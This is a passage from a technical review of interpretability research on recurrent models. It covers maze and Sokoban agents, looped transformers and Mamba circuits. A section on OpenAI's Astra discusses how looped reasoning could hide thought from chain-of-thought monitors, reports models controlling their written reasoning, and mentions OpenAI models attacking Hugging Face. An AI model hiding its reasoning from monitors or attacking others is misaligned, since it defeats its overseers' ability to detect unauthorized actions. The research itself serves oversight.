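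Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to find the relevant directions. This method pairs directions in the hidden state with features of the agent's path so that the two correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was above 0.7 for all ten leading pairs. It dropped sharply after the third pair for random states constructed to produce the same actions, so the match was not just a consequence of choosing the right actions.

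Li and colleagues then took a hidden state from an agent that had already settled on its route and injected it at the start of an episode. Agents starting with an empty memory most often needed about 250 steps to converge, while those given the injected state most often needed about 50. The most common number of steps stayed at about 50 when the team kept only the top correlated directions and randomized the rest. As a negative control, they randomized the top directions and kept the rest, and the number returned to about 250.

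The useful part of the injected state probably lies mostly in the top directions, because randomizing them slowed the agent, while randomizing all the other directions did no comparable harm. Without the second result, the slowdown might have been explained by the network being in an abnormal state. One injection was enough, probably because the state was already on a loop that attracts nearby states, much as a single patch is enough to flip the one-unit memory.

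None of these conditions used a converged state from a different maze. If such a state also cut the peak to 50 steps, the injection might be switching the agent from exploring to moving purposefully, without supplying a route. Li and colleagues interpret the top directions as a navigation map, which this resampled control would test more directly. They ran the injection only on the maze-trained GRU, although they found closed loops in other architectures and games.

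### Reading and altering looped language models

With looped transformers, an analyst also has to choose which loops to change. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared two looped models. Ouro-2.6B sends its input through all 48 layers four times. It was trained so that the state at the end of every loop could be read as a next-token prediction. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a four-layer core that can repeat a variable number of times, and two closing layers. It feeds the output of the opening layers back in at every repetition, and only its final output was scored during training. Wang and Reid ran the core 16 times.

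They first unrolled each model into virtual layers. In Ouro, layer $\ell$ in loop $s$ becomes virtual layer $48s + \ell$, counting both from zero. Ouro has 192 virtual layers and Huginn has 68. Ordinary recording tools attach to physical layers and silently keep only the activation from the last loop. Huginn's code can also run its repetitions with gradients switched off, which makes every Jacobian through them exactly zero without raising an error.

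The Jacobian lens translates a state in the middle of the model into words. For a virtual layer $v$ and a later target layer $t$, it averages the Jacobian over many prompts:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right].$$

Multiplying a state by this matrix estimates the state's effect at the target, and the model's output weights convert the result into scores for words. The lens also gives each word a direction at layer $v$, which researchers can remove or swap for another word's direction. Averaging over prompts limits the lens's range. If a small change moves the target up on one prompt and down on another, the two effects cancel, and over long distances most effects cancel this way.

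The riddle "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" does not contain the word "Italy". When Wang and Reid aimed the lens at Ouro's final layer, it returned only punctuation throughout the first three loops. With separate lenses aimed at the end of each loop, the middle layers of the first loop read as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", those of the second loop read as "Italy", and later loops kept "Italy".

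Wang and Reid then used an averaged Jacobian to translate the state from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. The concept "Italy" was readable at both ends but didn't survive the translation. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, the same concept survived translation across 39 layers, even though the translation was no more accurate overall. Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro turns its intermediate results into an output-like format at the end of each loop, and that the next loop encodes them again. The failed translation shows that no single linear map carries the concept across the boundary, but a nonlinear step could still preserve it.

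### A null result that vanished

Wang and Reid tested whether the concept directions matter by removing them and counting how many previously correct answers stayed correct. In the table, "early" means loop 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last group of repetitions in Huginn.

| Directions removed | Where | Ouro, answers kept of 42 | Huginn, answers kept of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | Early and later | 30 | 17 |
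| One concept | Early only | 42 | 28 |
| One concept | Last only | 32 | 17 |
| Ten concepts | Early and later | 0 | 1 |
| Ten concepts | Early only | 6 | 27 |
| Ten concepts | Last only | 0 | 0 |
| Ten random words | Early and later | 37 | 26 |

A narrow ablation that removed one concept from loop 2 of Ouro had no effect on any answer. But when Wang and Reid used a wide ablation, removing the ten word directions that best reconstructed each state, the model kept only 6 of 42 answers. Later loops can restore one missing direction, but not this much of the state. From the narrow ablation alone, a researcher could have wrongly concluded that loop 2 was irrelevant, or that later loops could rebuild whatever it contained. A version of Ouro with further training on reasoning kept 97% of its answers after the narrow ablation and 11% after the wide one.

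The control with random words shows that removing ten arbitrary directions is not enough to cause this damage. But the ten best directions contain more of the state than ten random ones, so the real ablation probably changed the state more. A control that removed an equally large part of the state would be stronger.

In Huginn, the early ablation still had no clear effect when extended to ten directions, and the model kept 27 of 28 answers. This is much better evidence than the single-direction result that the ablated content doesn't matter at that point, or that the model can replace it.

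Wang and Reid also replaced one concept with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. If the concept is a country, for example, the model should give the answer for the new country. Each category below had 48 trials. In a fourth category, numbers, the answer never changed under any condition.

| Ouro loops altered | Countries | Months | Animals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
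| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7% |

Wang and Reid conclude that a change must cover every remaining loop. The totals support this, but for countries, changing a single loop worked almost as well as changing all three. Whether a change must be sustained therefore depends on the concept. Doubling the strength of the change made it much less effective, perhaps because this pushed the state outside its normal range.

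Changes to loop 2 and loop 4 also failed for different reasons. In failed trials with loop 2, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 among possible next tokens, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place. With loop 4, the original answer was already in first place, and the change raised the new one only to rank 11. This suggests that later loops can undo an early change, and that a late change may come after the model has settled on its answer.

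### Huginn's short window

In Huginn, each lens worked only for about the last two repetitions before its target. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at repetition 4 decoded "Tokyo" at repetitions 2 and 3. Lenses aimed at repetitions 8, 12 and 16 decoded it shortly before their targets. The answer was therefore available almost throughout, but this could not be seen with any single lens, and an analyst using only the last one would have placed the answer's first appearance far too late.

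Interventions before the last group of repetitions also had little effect. Wang and Reid altered 13% of answers by swapping concepts in all of the last three groups, and also 13% by swapping them in only the last group. Swapping them in only the second-to-last group altered 3%. These rates are low partly because Huginn answered only 28 of the 64 unaltered questions correctly.

To find out how the answer persists, Wang and Reid intervened on the input that Huginn feeds back into its core. When they set this input to zero from repetition 8 onwards, the answer's median rank went from 11 to 2,749 in one repetition and soon reached chance level. When they replaced it with the input from a prompt that differed by one word, the final output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when only the last few repetitions remained. The old answer faded within about two repetitions.

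Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing its answer from the input, rather than storing it as the one-unit memory does. The substitution is better evidence for this because it uses only inputs the model could normally receive, while zeroing may have disrupted the core in other ways. Neither experiment cleanly measures how long the state would hold the answer by itself, since zeroing may damage the state and substitution overwrites it.

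The comparison also can't establish which design feature causes the difference between the models. Ouro and Huginn differ in their training objective, their repeated input and the size of their loops, and Wang and Reid studied one pretrained model of each kind.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

Looped models became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, a model it was about to release. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Critics worried about the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. Companies monitor this text for signs that an agent is doing something unauthorized. A model that does more of its reasoning by passing vectors through a loop may write less of that reasoning down.

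Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

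OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another before the model emits a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times, so the data pass through eight layers. On this argument, the model has no more room for unwritten reasoning than an ordinary eight-layer transformer. Raschka similarly notes that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a chain of thought, and that a larger ordinary model might also need to write fewer steps.

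Pachocki's reply is a good answer to the claim that any loop makes a model unreadable, but it leaves two objections, both quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI had set the number of loops low but could easily raise it. Some looped models allow this, including Huginn, whose users choose the number of repetitions. Geoffrey Irving objected that limiting depth gives little assurance unless the limit is very low, and said that complexity experts he had consulted agreed. If he is right, keeping close to GPT-4's depth shows that Astra is not a radical departure, but not that either model is too shallow for important reasoning to stay hidden.

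The results from Ouro suggest that a looped model's internal states can still be readable. By the end of its third loop, Ouro's most likely next token already matches its final choice 92% of the time. A monitor could read that prediction, but it would reveal much less than several sentences of reasoning. Ouro's training also specifically encouraged readable states, so Astra's may be less readable.

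Pachocki had also said in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming more fragile for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Two months later, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues (2026) reported that architecture plays some part. Certain architectural changes made models better at reasoning without a written chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could make models better at controlling what they write. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

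Astra shows a large increase in that kind of control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show whether recurrence contributed. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations instead of text. For a looped model, developers would need to test such a monitor at every loop and with more than one width of ablation, since testing Ouro's second loop with only a narrow ablation would have missed content that most of its answers depended on.

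## Testing a claim about planning: the Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and looking ahead is a large advantage. Researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play the game well without giving it a search procedure, and other groups have since tried to determine whether it plans. The evidence now includes the agent's behaviour and the effects of interventions on its hidden state and weights.

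### The DRC agent

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state is laid out like the board, with a vector of numbers for every square. Each square is updated with the same weights, using only information from that square and its eight neighbours. DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before every move, which makes nine layer updates per move. Each run of the stack is called a "tick".

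Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number per square. On a 10 × 10 board, the hidden state has 96 maps, or 9,600 numbers, and the LSTM cells hold another 9,600. A small conventional network converts the last layer's maps into a move. Information spreads by one square per layer update, except through a pooling connection that broadcasts summaries across the board.

The agent learned from rewards alone. In the most closely studied version, it earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. This kind of training is called model-free because the agent has no built-in simulator of the game.

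### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planning agent should cope with new levels, learn from little data and play better when it has longer to think. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the standard set. To test the effect of thinking time, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it kept receiving the same picture while its state continued to update. This raised its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not improve a plain LSTM's.

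*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* repeated the test on a newly trained DRC(3,3) and found that six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. In *Interpreting learned search*, a follow-up on the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that this rate rose from 76.6% without thinking time to 81.3% with it. On hard levels, it rose from 42.8% to 49.7%. Much of the benefit came from avoiding greedy mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not have that time.

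The agent also often walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step costs reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles that began in the first five moves. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. In those levels, the circle mattered only because it gave the agent extra time to compute.

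So the agent spends time computing something useful before it commits to a move. That computation need not be a plan, because information crosses the board slowly and almost any calculation involving distant squares would benefit from a few more updates. The researchers also found no correlation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

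### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required more than behavioural evidence of planning. They defined an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained their own DRC(3,3) on a symbolic version of the 8 × 8 playable area and looked for two pieces of information at every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never.

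The probes for both questions each read the 32 cell-state numbers at one square in one layer, and each had only 160 parameters. They did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Probes that also read the eight neighbouring squares did little better, so the network seems to store each planned move at the square where it will happen. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. When the team held the agent still for five steps, the predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks.

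To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's "never" vector to the state at squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent took it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another set of 200 they were for a box.

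| Layer altered | Agent rerouted | Agent rerouted, random vectors | Box rerouted | Box rerouted, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the real ones. Their success rates for the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. Some random vectors must therefore have rerouted the agent often, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route makes the agent avoid it. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, since random vectors almost never worked there. The 200 levels in each set are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

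*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested similar probes on hard levels from the standard collection. Adding a fixed vector did not work reliably there, so the team used the smallest change that raises the probe's reading to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the probe's weight vector. With $p = (3,4)$, $h = (1,1)$ and $\alpha = 30$, the original reading is 7. The formula adds 23/25 of $p$, which gives $h' = (3.76, 4.68)$ and a reading of exactly 30. The team also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

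This method changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 82.5% of cases for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions. Both are "best-case" scores, meaning that the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock. The average success rates across the alternatives were 49.3% and 7.1%. The lenient score is reasonable because the agent often resisted pushes that would have ruined the level, but allowing three attempts also raises the score automatically. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The 82.5% is good evidence that the agent uses the box plan, but it overstates the chance that a given edit will work.

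### From probes to channels

A probe combines many channels and doesn't show how the network built the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore inspected each of the 96 channels of the hidden state and grouped them by what they appeared to represent.

| Group | Number of channels | Where the activation is high |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
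| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Squares on routes in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's square, or the whole board, for the next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The 59 channels for box movement, agent movement and combined paths are called "path channels". Activity in a box-down channel at a square means that a box there will move down. Some channels use negative values to mark a planned move, and many maps are shifted by a square or two from the board, so an analyst who overlaid the raw maps on a level would misread them.

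The network needs more than one channel per direction because two boxes may cross the same square at different times and in different directions. It has short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for about ten to fifty steps ahead. Suppose one box will soon move right from a square and another will later move down from it. The long-term down channel is active from early on, while the short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel through one of the LSTM's gates. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the later move passes into the short-term down channel.

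### How a route forms

The network extends routes using its convolution kernels, small grids of weights that pass information to each square from its neighbours. The table shows a 3 × 3 patch with a wall in the middle and open floor around the patch for the agent to stand on. It marks the moves on the box's two shortest routes to the target.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
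| **Row 1** | Box: down or right | Right | Down |
| **Row 2** | Down | Wall | Down |
| **Row 3** | Right | Right | Target |

The kernels that take the picture as input start both routes at both ends. They activate "down" and "right" on the box's square. They also activate "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above it, since pushing the box in that direction from either square would move it onto the target.

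Extension kernels then lengthen each piece. A forward kernel copies "down" from the box's square to the square below, because that is where the pushed box would land. A backward kernel copies "right" from the middle of the bottom row to the bottom-left corner. The two pieces now meet, completing the down-then-right route. The other route forms the same way at the same time. Working from the box alone would have taken three extensions instead of one. Separate turn kernels switch a route from one direction to another. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a route tends to turn only where it can't continue straight.

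Two directions are now active on the box's square, and the short-term channels compete. Suppose "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50, and each update replaces each value with 1.5 times itself minus the other, limited to between 0 and 1. The pair goes to (0.40, 0.15) and then (0.45, 0), after which "down" rises to 1. Without the subtraction, both would reach 1 and the network would hold two contradictory plans. These numbers are invented, but the trained kernels also make the channels inhibit each other. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

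Adding a wall in the middle of the bottom row blocks the lower route. That route has "down" at 0.6 on the box's square, "down" at 0.3 on the square below, and "right" at 0.3 in the corner, next to the wall. The wall square takes a negative value, say −1. If each square adds the next square's negative value to its own, the corner falls to −0.7, the square above it to −0.4 and the box's square to 0.2. "Right" on the box's square, still at 0.5, now has the higher value. The kernels that extend a good route backward thus also pass negative values back along a blocked one, so an alternative can take over.

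Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a 20 × 20 level. A route growing backward from the target ran into a wall and faded, and another route replaced it and reached the box. When they made the negative activations near the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

They then repeated the edit on 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had lost more than half its activation beside a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They say the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition and from rules for avoiding deadlocks. This is plausible, though they did not filter out those cases to check. A positive square also supports a route as well as no longer suppressing it, so setting the square to zero would be a cleaner test of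 pruning.

### Removing memory from the path channels

If path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should hurt performance more than erasing the memory of the other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with an ablation designed for recurrent networks. They ran the network on the previous observation from a blank state and replaced the activations of one group of channels with the result. Those channels kept what they could compute from that single observation but lost anything accumulated earlier.

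| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 randomly chosen path channels | 41.3% |

The last row controls for group size, because the path group is larger and removing more channels would normally do more damage. Removing 37 path channels still did about four times as much damage as removing 37 other channels. But this control matches only the number of channels, and path channels might also differ from the others in the size of their activations.

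The result for the other 37 channels comes close to a sufficiency test for memory, because the network kept most of its performance when only the path channels held stored information. The other channels can still be important, even though performance dropped by only 10.5%. They include the next-action channels, which relay every move. Erasing the memory of these channels has little effect because the network recomputes them at each step.

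The LSTM cells are a further complication. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state at the start of every step with its average, the solve rate fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels. They reasonably concentrated on the hidden state, but the cell state's effect is also sizeable.

### Steering with channels

Editing the labelled channels directly is a stronger test of the labels. Taufeeque and colleagues changed channel activations on 10,000 transitions and measured how often they could make the agent take any alternative action. This is the same kind of lenient score as before.

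| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box directions | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent directions | 20.7% |

For boxes, the channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The probe had already found most of what could be steered. For the agent's own movement, the channels did much better, but their 53.2% is still low for a set of channels that supposedly holds the agent's path.

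Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score to the choice of test cases, which included pushes. Agent-movement channels control the next step only when the agent is walking between boxes. During a push, the box channels determine the move, so editing the agent channels has little effect. If editing the agent channels always worked between pushes and never during them, a sample with 53% walking steps would produce this score. Scoring the two kinds of step separately would show whether this explanation is correct.

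The near-perfect scores for next-action channels are the least informative about planning, because these channels sit just before the output and any agent must represent its next move somewhere, whether it plans or not.

### A prediction about larger levels

The network learned on small boards, so its kernels needed to carry a route only a short distance. On larger boards, the activation faded after 10 to 15 squares and routes failed to meet. If this fading is why the agent fails there, strengthening the kernels should let it solve larger levels without retraining.

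Suppose each extension keeps 90% of the activation. Then 35% is left after 10 squares, and only 1.5% after 40. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the signal no longer fades, and the network's squashing functions stop it from growing without limit.

The network's usual output stage accepts only 10 × 10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a 135-parameter probe that picks the next move. With this probe, the original network solved zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15 and failed on every larger one. Scaling the kernels by 1.2 extended its range to 25 × 25. Scaling also let the network solve a 40 × 40 version of the level with the blocked route, which the original network could not solve, but the paper is inconsistent about the factor. The main text reports success with 1.4, whereas an appendix reports success with 1.2 and a plan stuck in a loop with 1.4. Both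 factors would be worth testing in a replication. A loop would not be surprising, since a factor that is too large would also stop the network from discarding mistaken routes.

This is strong evidence for the extension mechanism because the experiment repaired a specific failure. Most ablations break something, and a network can break for many reasons. Few explanations other than fading activation would make us expect multiplying the kernels by a constant to help.

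Taufeeque and colleagues also extended their analysis to four networks trained from other seeds, since retraining can produce a different mechanism. The percentages above all come from the original network, so they don't measure how much each effect varies between training runs. Bush and colleagues provide some independent support, because routes also grew from both boxes and targets in their DRC(3,3), which had a different input format and much less training.

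### What remains unexplained

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, but they also report that some of the 21 matter on difficult levels. The unlabelled channels are also not sharply distinct from the path channels. When the team predicted each channel's activation from the board and the agent's future moves, the average correlation was 0.40 for unlabelled channels and 0.48 for combined-path channels. When they used the board alone, the average for unlabelled channels was 0.16. The unlabelled channels evidently carry some information about future moves, and some may be unrecognised path channels.

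Some behaviour is also unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The account does not cover how the agent decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, can change which route wins for no apparent reason. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets within about 10 to 15 squares rather than in every direction, and the known kernels do not explain this.

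The most demanding test would be to write the proposed algorithm as a separate program and check whether it makes the same decisions as the network. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they tried to code such an abstract causal graph, but this did not work well, and neither did automated circuit discovery or network pruning. Their evidence for the individual mechanisms is good, but nobody has shown that together they are enough to play the game.

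### Is it planning?

The network clearly meets two of Bush's three conditions, since it forms sequences of future moves and those sequences influence what it does. It is harder to judge whether it meets the third, evaluation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. The team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The later work partly changes that conclusion, because it found that two routes can be active at once, that an obstacle weakens the route that runs into it, and that the stronger route suppresses the weaker one.

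But a route's strength is not an estimate of the reward it would bring. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. Each step reduces the reward, so the shorter route was better, but the network took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network took the shorter one. The network seems to take whichever route connects first with a strong signal. This is usually a short route, because short routes take fewer updates to build.

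The researchers' wording has varied. *Interpreting learned search* calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself pursues a goal by optimizing, and treats the activations as the counterpart of a value function. The conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list only "sort of a value function". The published version of the paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "planning-like algorithm".

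"Planning" seems a fair word for what the network does, since it assembles a route before acting, applies learned rules about where a push will move a box, and abandons routes that hit walls. "Search" suggests that it also compares outcomes, which the evidence does not support. It is also debatable how much the label "mesa-optimizer" adds. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network from the same line of research that can connect any two points in a maze. The post calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" but considers its range of goals too limited to reveal much about more capable learned optimizers. The Sokoban network handles several boxes and irreversible moves, but its goal is similarly narrow because its kernels can only build routes that take boxes to targets and the agent to boxes.

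## Following information through state-space language models

The hidden state of a state-space language model mixes traces of everything the model has read, so an analyst can't inspect it square by square like the Sokoban network's map. Information can also pass between neighbouring words through a short convolution, which is easy to overlook. In one study of Mamba, a well-designed intervention experiment pointed to the wrong mechanism until the researchers examined the convolution separately.

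### Inside a Mamba layer

Mamba keeps a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. Researchers call the running totals the residual stream. A layer works in five steps.

1. Two matrices turn a token's vector into two longer ones, one for the main path and one for a gate. In Mamba-130M, the original vector has 768 numbers and the longer ones have 1,536 each. These 1,536 positions are the layer's channels.
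2. In each channel of the main path, a short convolution takes a weighted sum of the current token's value and the values of the three tokens before it. The result passes through SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function.
3. Each channel updates its own part of the hidden state, usually 16 numbers, and reads one number out of it.
4. The gate vector passes through SiLU and multiplies these numbers, channel by channel.
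5. A final matrix shortens the result to the original length, and the layer adds it to the residual stream.

For one channel, step 3 is

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t a} \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t \cdot h_t + D x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the convolution's output in that channel, $a$ holds learned decay rates, $D$ is a learned constant, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer computes $\Delta_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the convolution's output at every token. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it adds new content. With a decay rate of 1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds new content at strength 0.1, while a step size of 3 keeps 5% and adds new content at strength 3.

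Information can move between tokens only in steps 2 and 3. The convolution carries it up to three tokens forward, and the state can carry it any distance. An analyst can intervene at several points along the way.

| Where to intervene, at token $t$ | What the change affects |
|---|---|
| Layer input | Everything the layer does with token $t$, including the gate |
| Convolution input | What token $t$ sends to itself and the next three tokens, and so to the state |
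| One slice of the convolution | What one token sends to one nearby position |
| Convolution output | What the layer forgets, writes and reads at token $t$ |
| Hidden state | Everything the layer has stored up to token $t$ |
| Layer output | What later layers receive at token $t$ |

The order of the steps also limits how finely an analyst can divide the state. The state is an exact sum with one term for each past input, but each input is an output of the convolution and mixes up to four tokens, so no term belongs to a single word.

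### Names at layer 39

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) was one of the first attempts to find a circuit in a Mamba model. The model was Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers numbered 0 to 47. Its task was to complete sentences like "Ann, Bob and Carol went to the office. Carol and Ann gave a necklace to". The correct answer is Bob, the only name that appears once, and the model was right about 96% of the time.

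Each prompt had a corrupted version in which a changed name led to a different answer. Resample ablation replaced one layer's input at one token with its value from the corrupted prompt, and layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Setting each layer's whole output to zero identified the same two layers, but about half of the model's layers could be removed at once with little loss.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested separately which layers move information between tokens, because a layer can be important without doing so. They replaced every layer's convolution inputs with those from the corrupted prompt, which stopped the layers from passing information specific to the original prompt between tokens. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, and layer 15 also appeared in every final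 set. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it seems to mostly process tokens separately.

In layer 39, the content that lasted in the state came from the token after each name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have shifted the names forward. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched individual slices of the convolution. Only the slice that reaches one token back from the position after the name mattered, so layer 39 does the shifting.

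They also swapped names inside the model by averaging the values entering the state update for each name and position, then subtracting the old name's average and adding the new one's. In over 95% of cases, this raised the new name's logit above the original's. The test is lenient, because a third token could still score higher than both names, but the result is good evidence that names have a simple additive form at this point in the model.

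The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions, but worked much less well when swapped between those and the last two, where names appear for the second time. The convolution can't account for this difference. In Mamba-370M, its weights for the token three back are always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so it reaches only two tokens back and can't distinguish the third name from the fifth. An earlier layer must have marked the repeated names, so although the answer passes through layer 39, part of finding the unrepeated name happens before it.

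Wang, Ge and colleagues later ran a similar name task on the smaller Mamba-130M in *Towards Universality* (2024) and found that names also enter its state one token late. Neither team knows why, and nobody has yet explained layer 15's role.

### Scoring every connection

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also searched for the circuit automatically. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an analyst can treat the path from any layer to any later layer as a separate connection. With 48 layers, the input embedding and the final output, there are 1,225 connections. Patching each one in its own run is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients:

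$$\text{score}_{i \to j} = (\text{corrupted output}_i - \text{output}_i) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{input}_j},$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task. If corruption changes layer $i$'s output by (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient at layer $j$ is (3, 1), the predicted change in $m$ is 0.5. Averaging the gradient over several partial patches improves this linear estimate.

The method sorts the connections by score and finds the smallest set that reaches a chosen accuracy, here 85%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then pruned this set with a slower method that tests connections one by one, including connections inside each layer. The final circuit reached 88% accuracy on new prompts and again contained the shift in layer 39's convolution.

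They also kept separate scores for each token, which show where in the sentence a connection matters and so make the method more useful for a recurrent model. This version retained some connections from layer 39 at tokens before the last one. Removing all of these connections reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so layer 39 delivers nearly all its useful output at the final token. The circuit was still broad. The embedding sent at least one name directly to 40 of the first 41 layers, and the scores do not show what most of those layers do with it.

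### A recall task with two possible mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler task, associative recall, in small models they trained themselves. The model reads pairs of keys and values, then a query that repeats one of the keys, and must give the value paired with that key. For example, after "K 4 P 7 T 2" and the query "P", the answer is 7. Each sequence had 32 pairs, and the vocabulary had 8,192 symbols.

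Transformers usually solve this by induction, which takes two layers. The first copies each key to the position of its value, so the position of 7 also records that P came before it. At the query, the second layer finds a position that recorded P and copies the value from there.

To see whether other models do the same, Arora and colleagues corrupted the key in the list, for example by changing the first P to R. The query then matches nothing and the model can only guess. They restored the original activations at one position between the two layers and measured the likelihood the model gave to the correct answer. Each position tests a different account:

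- Recovery at the value means that the first layer had copied the key there, as induction requires.
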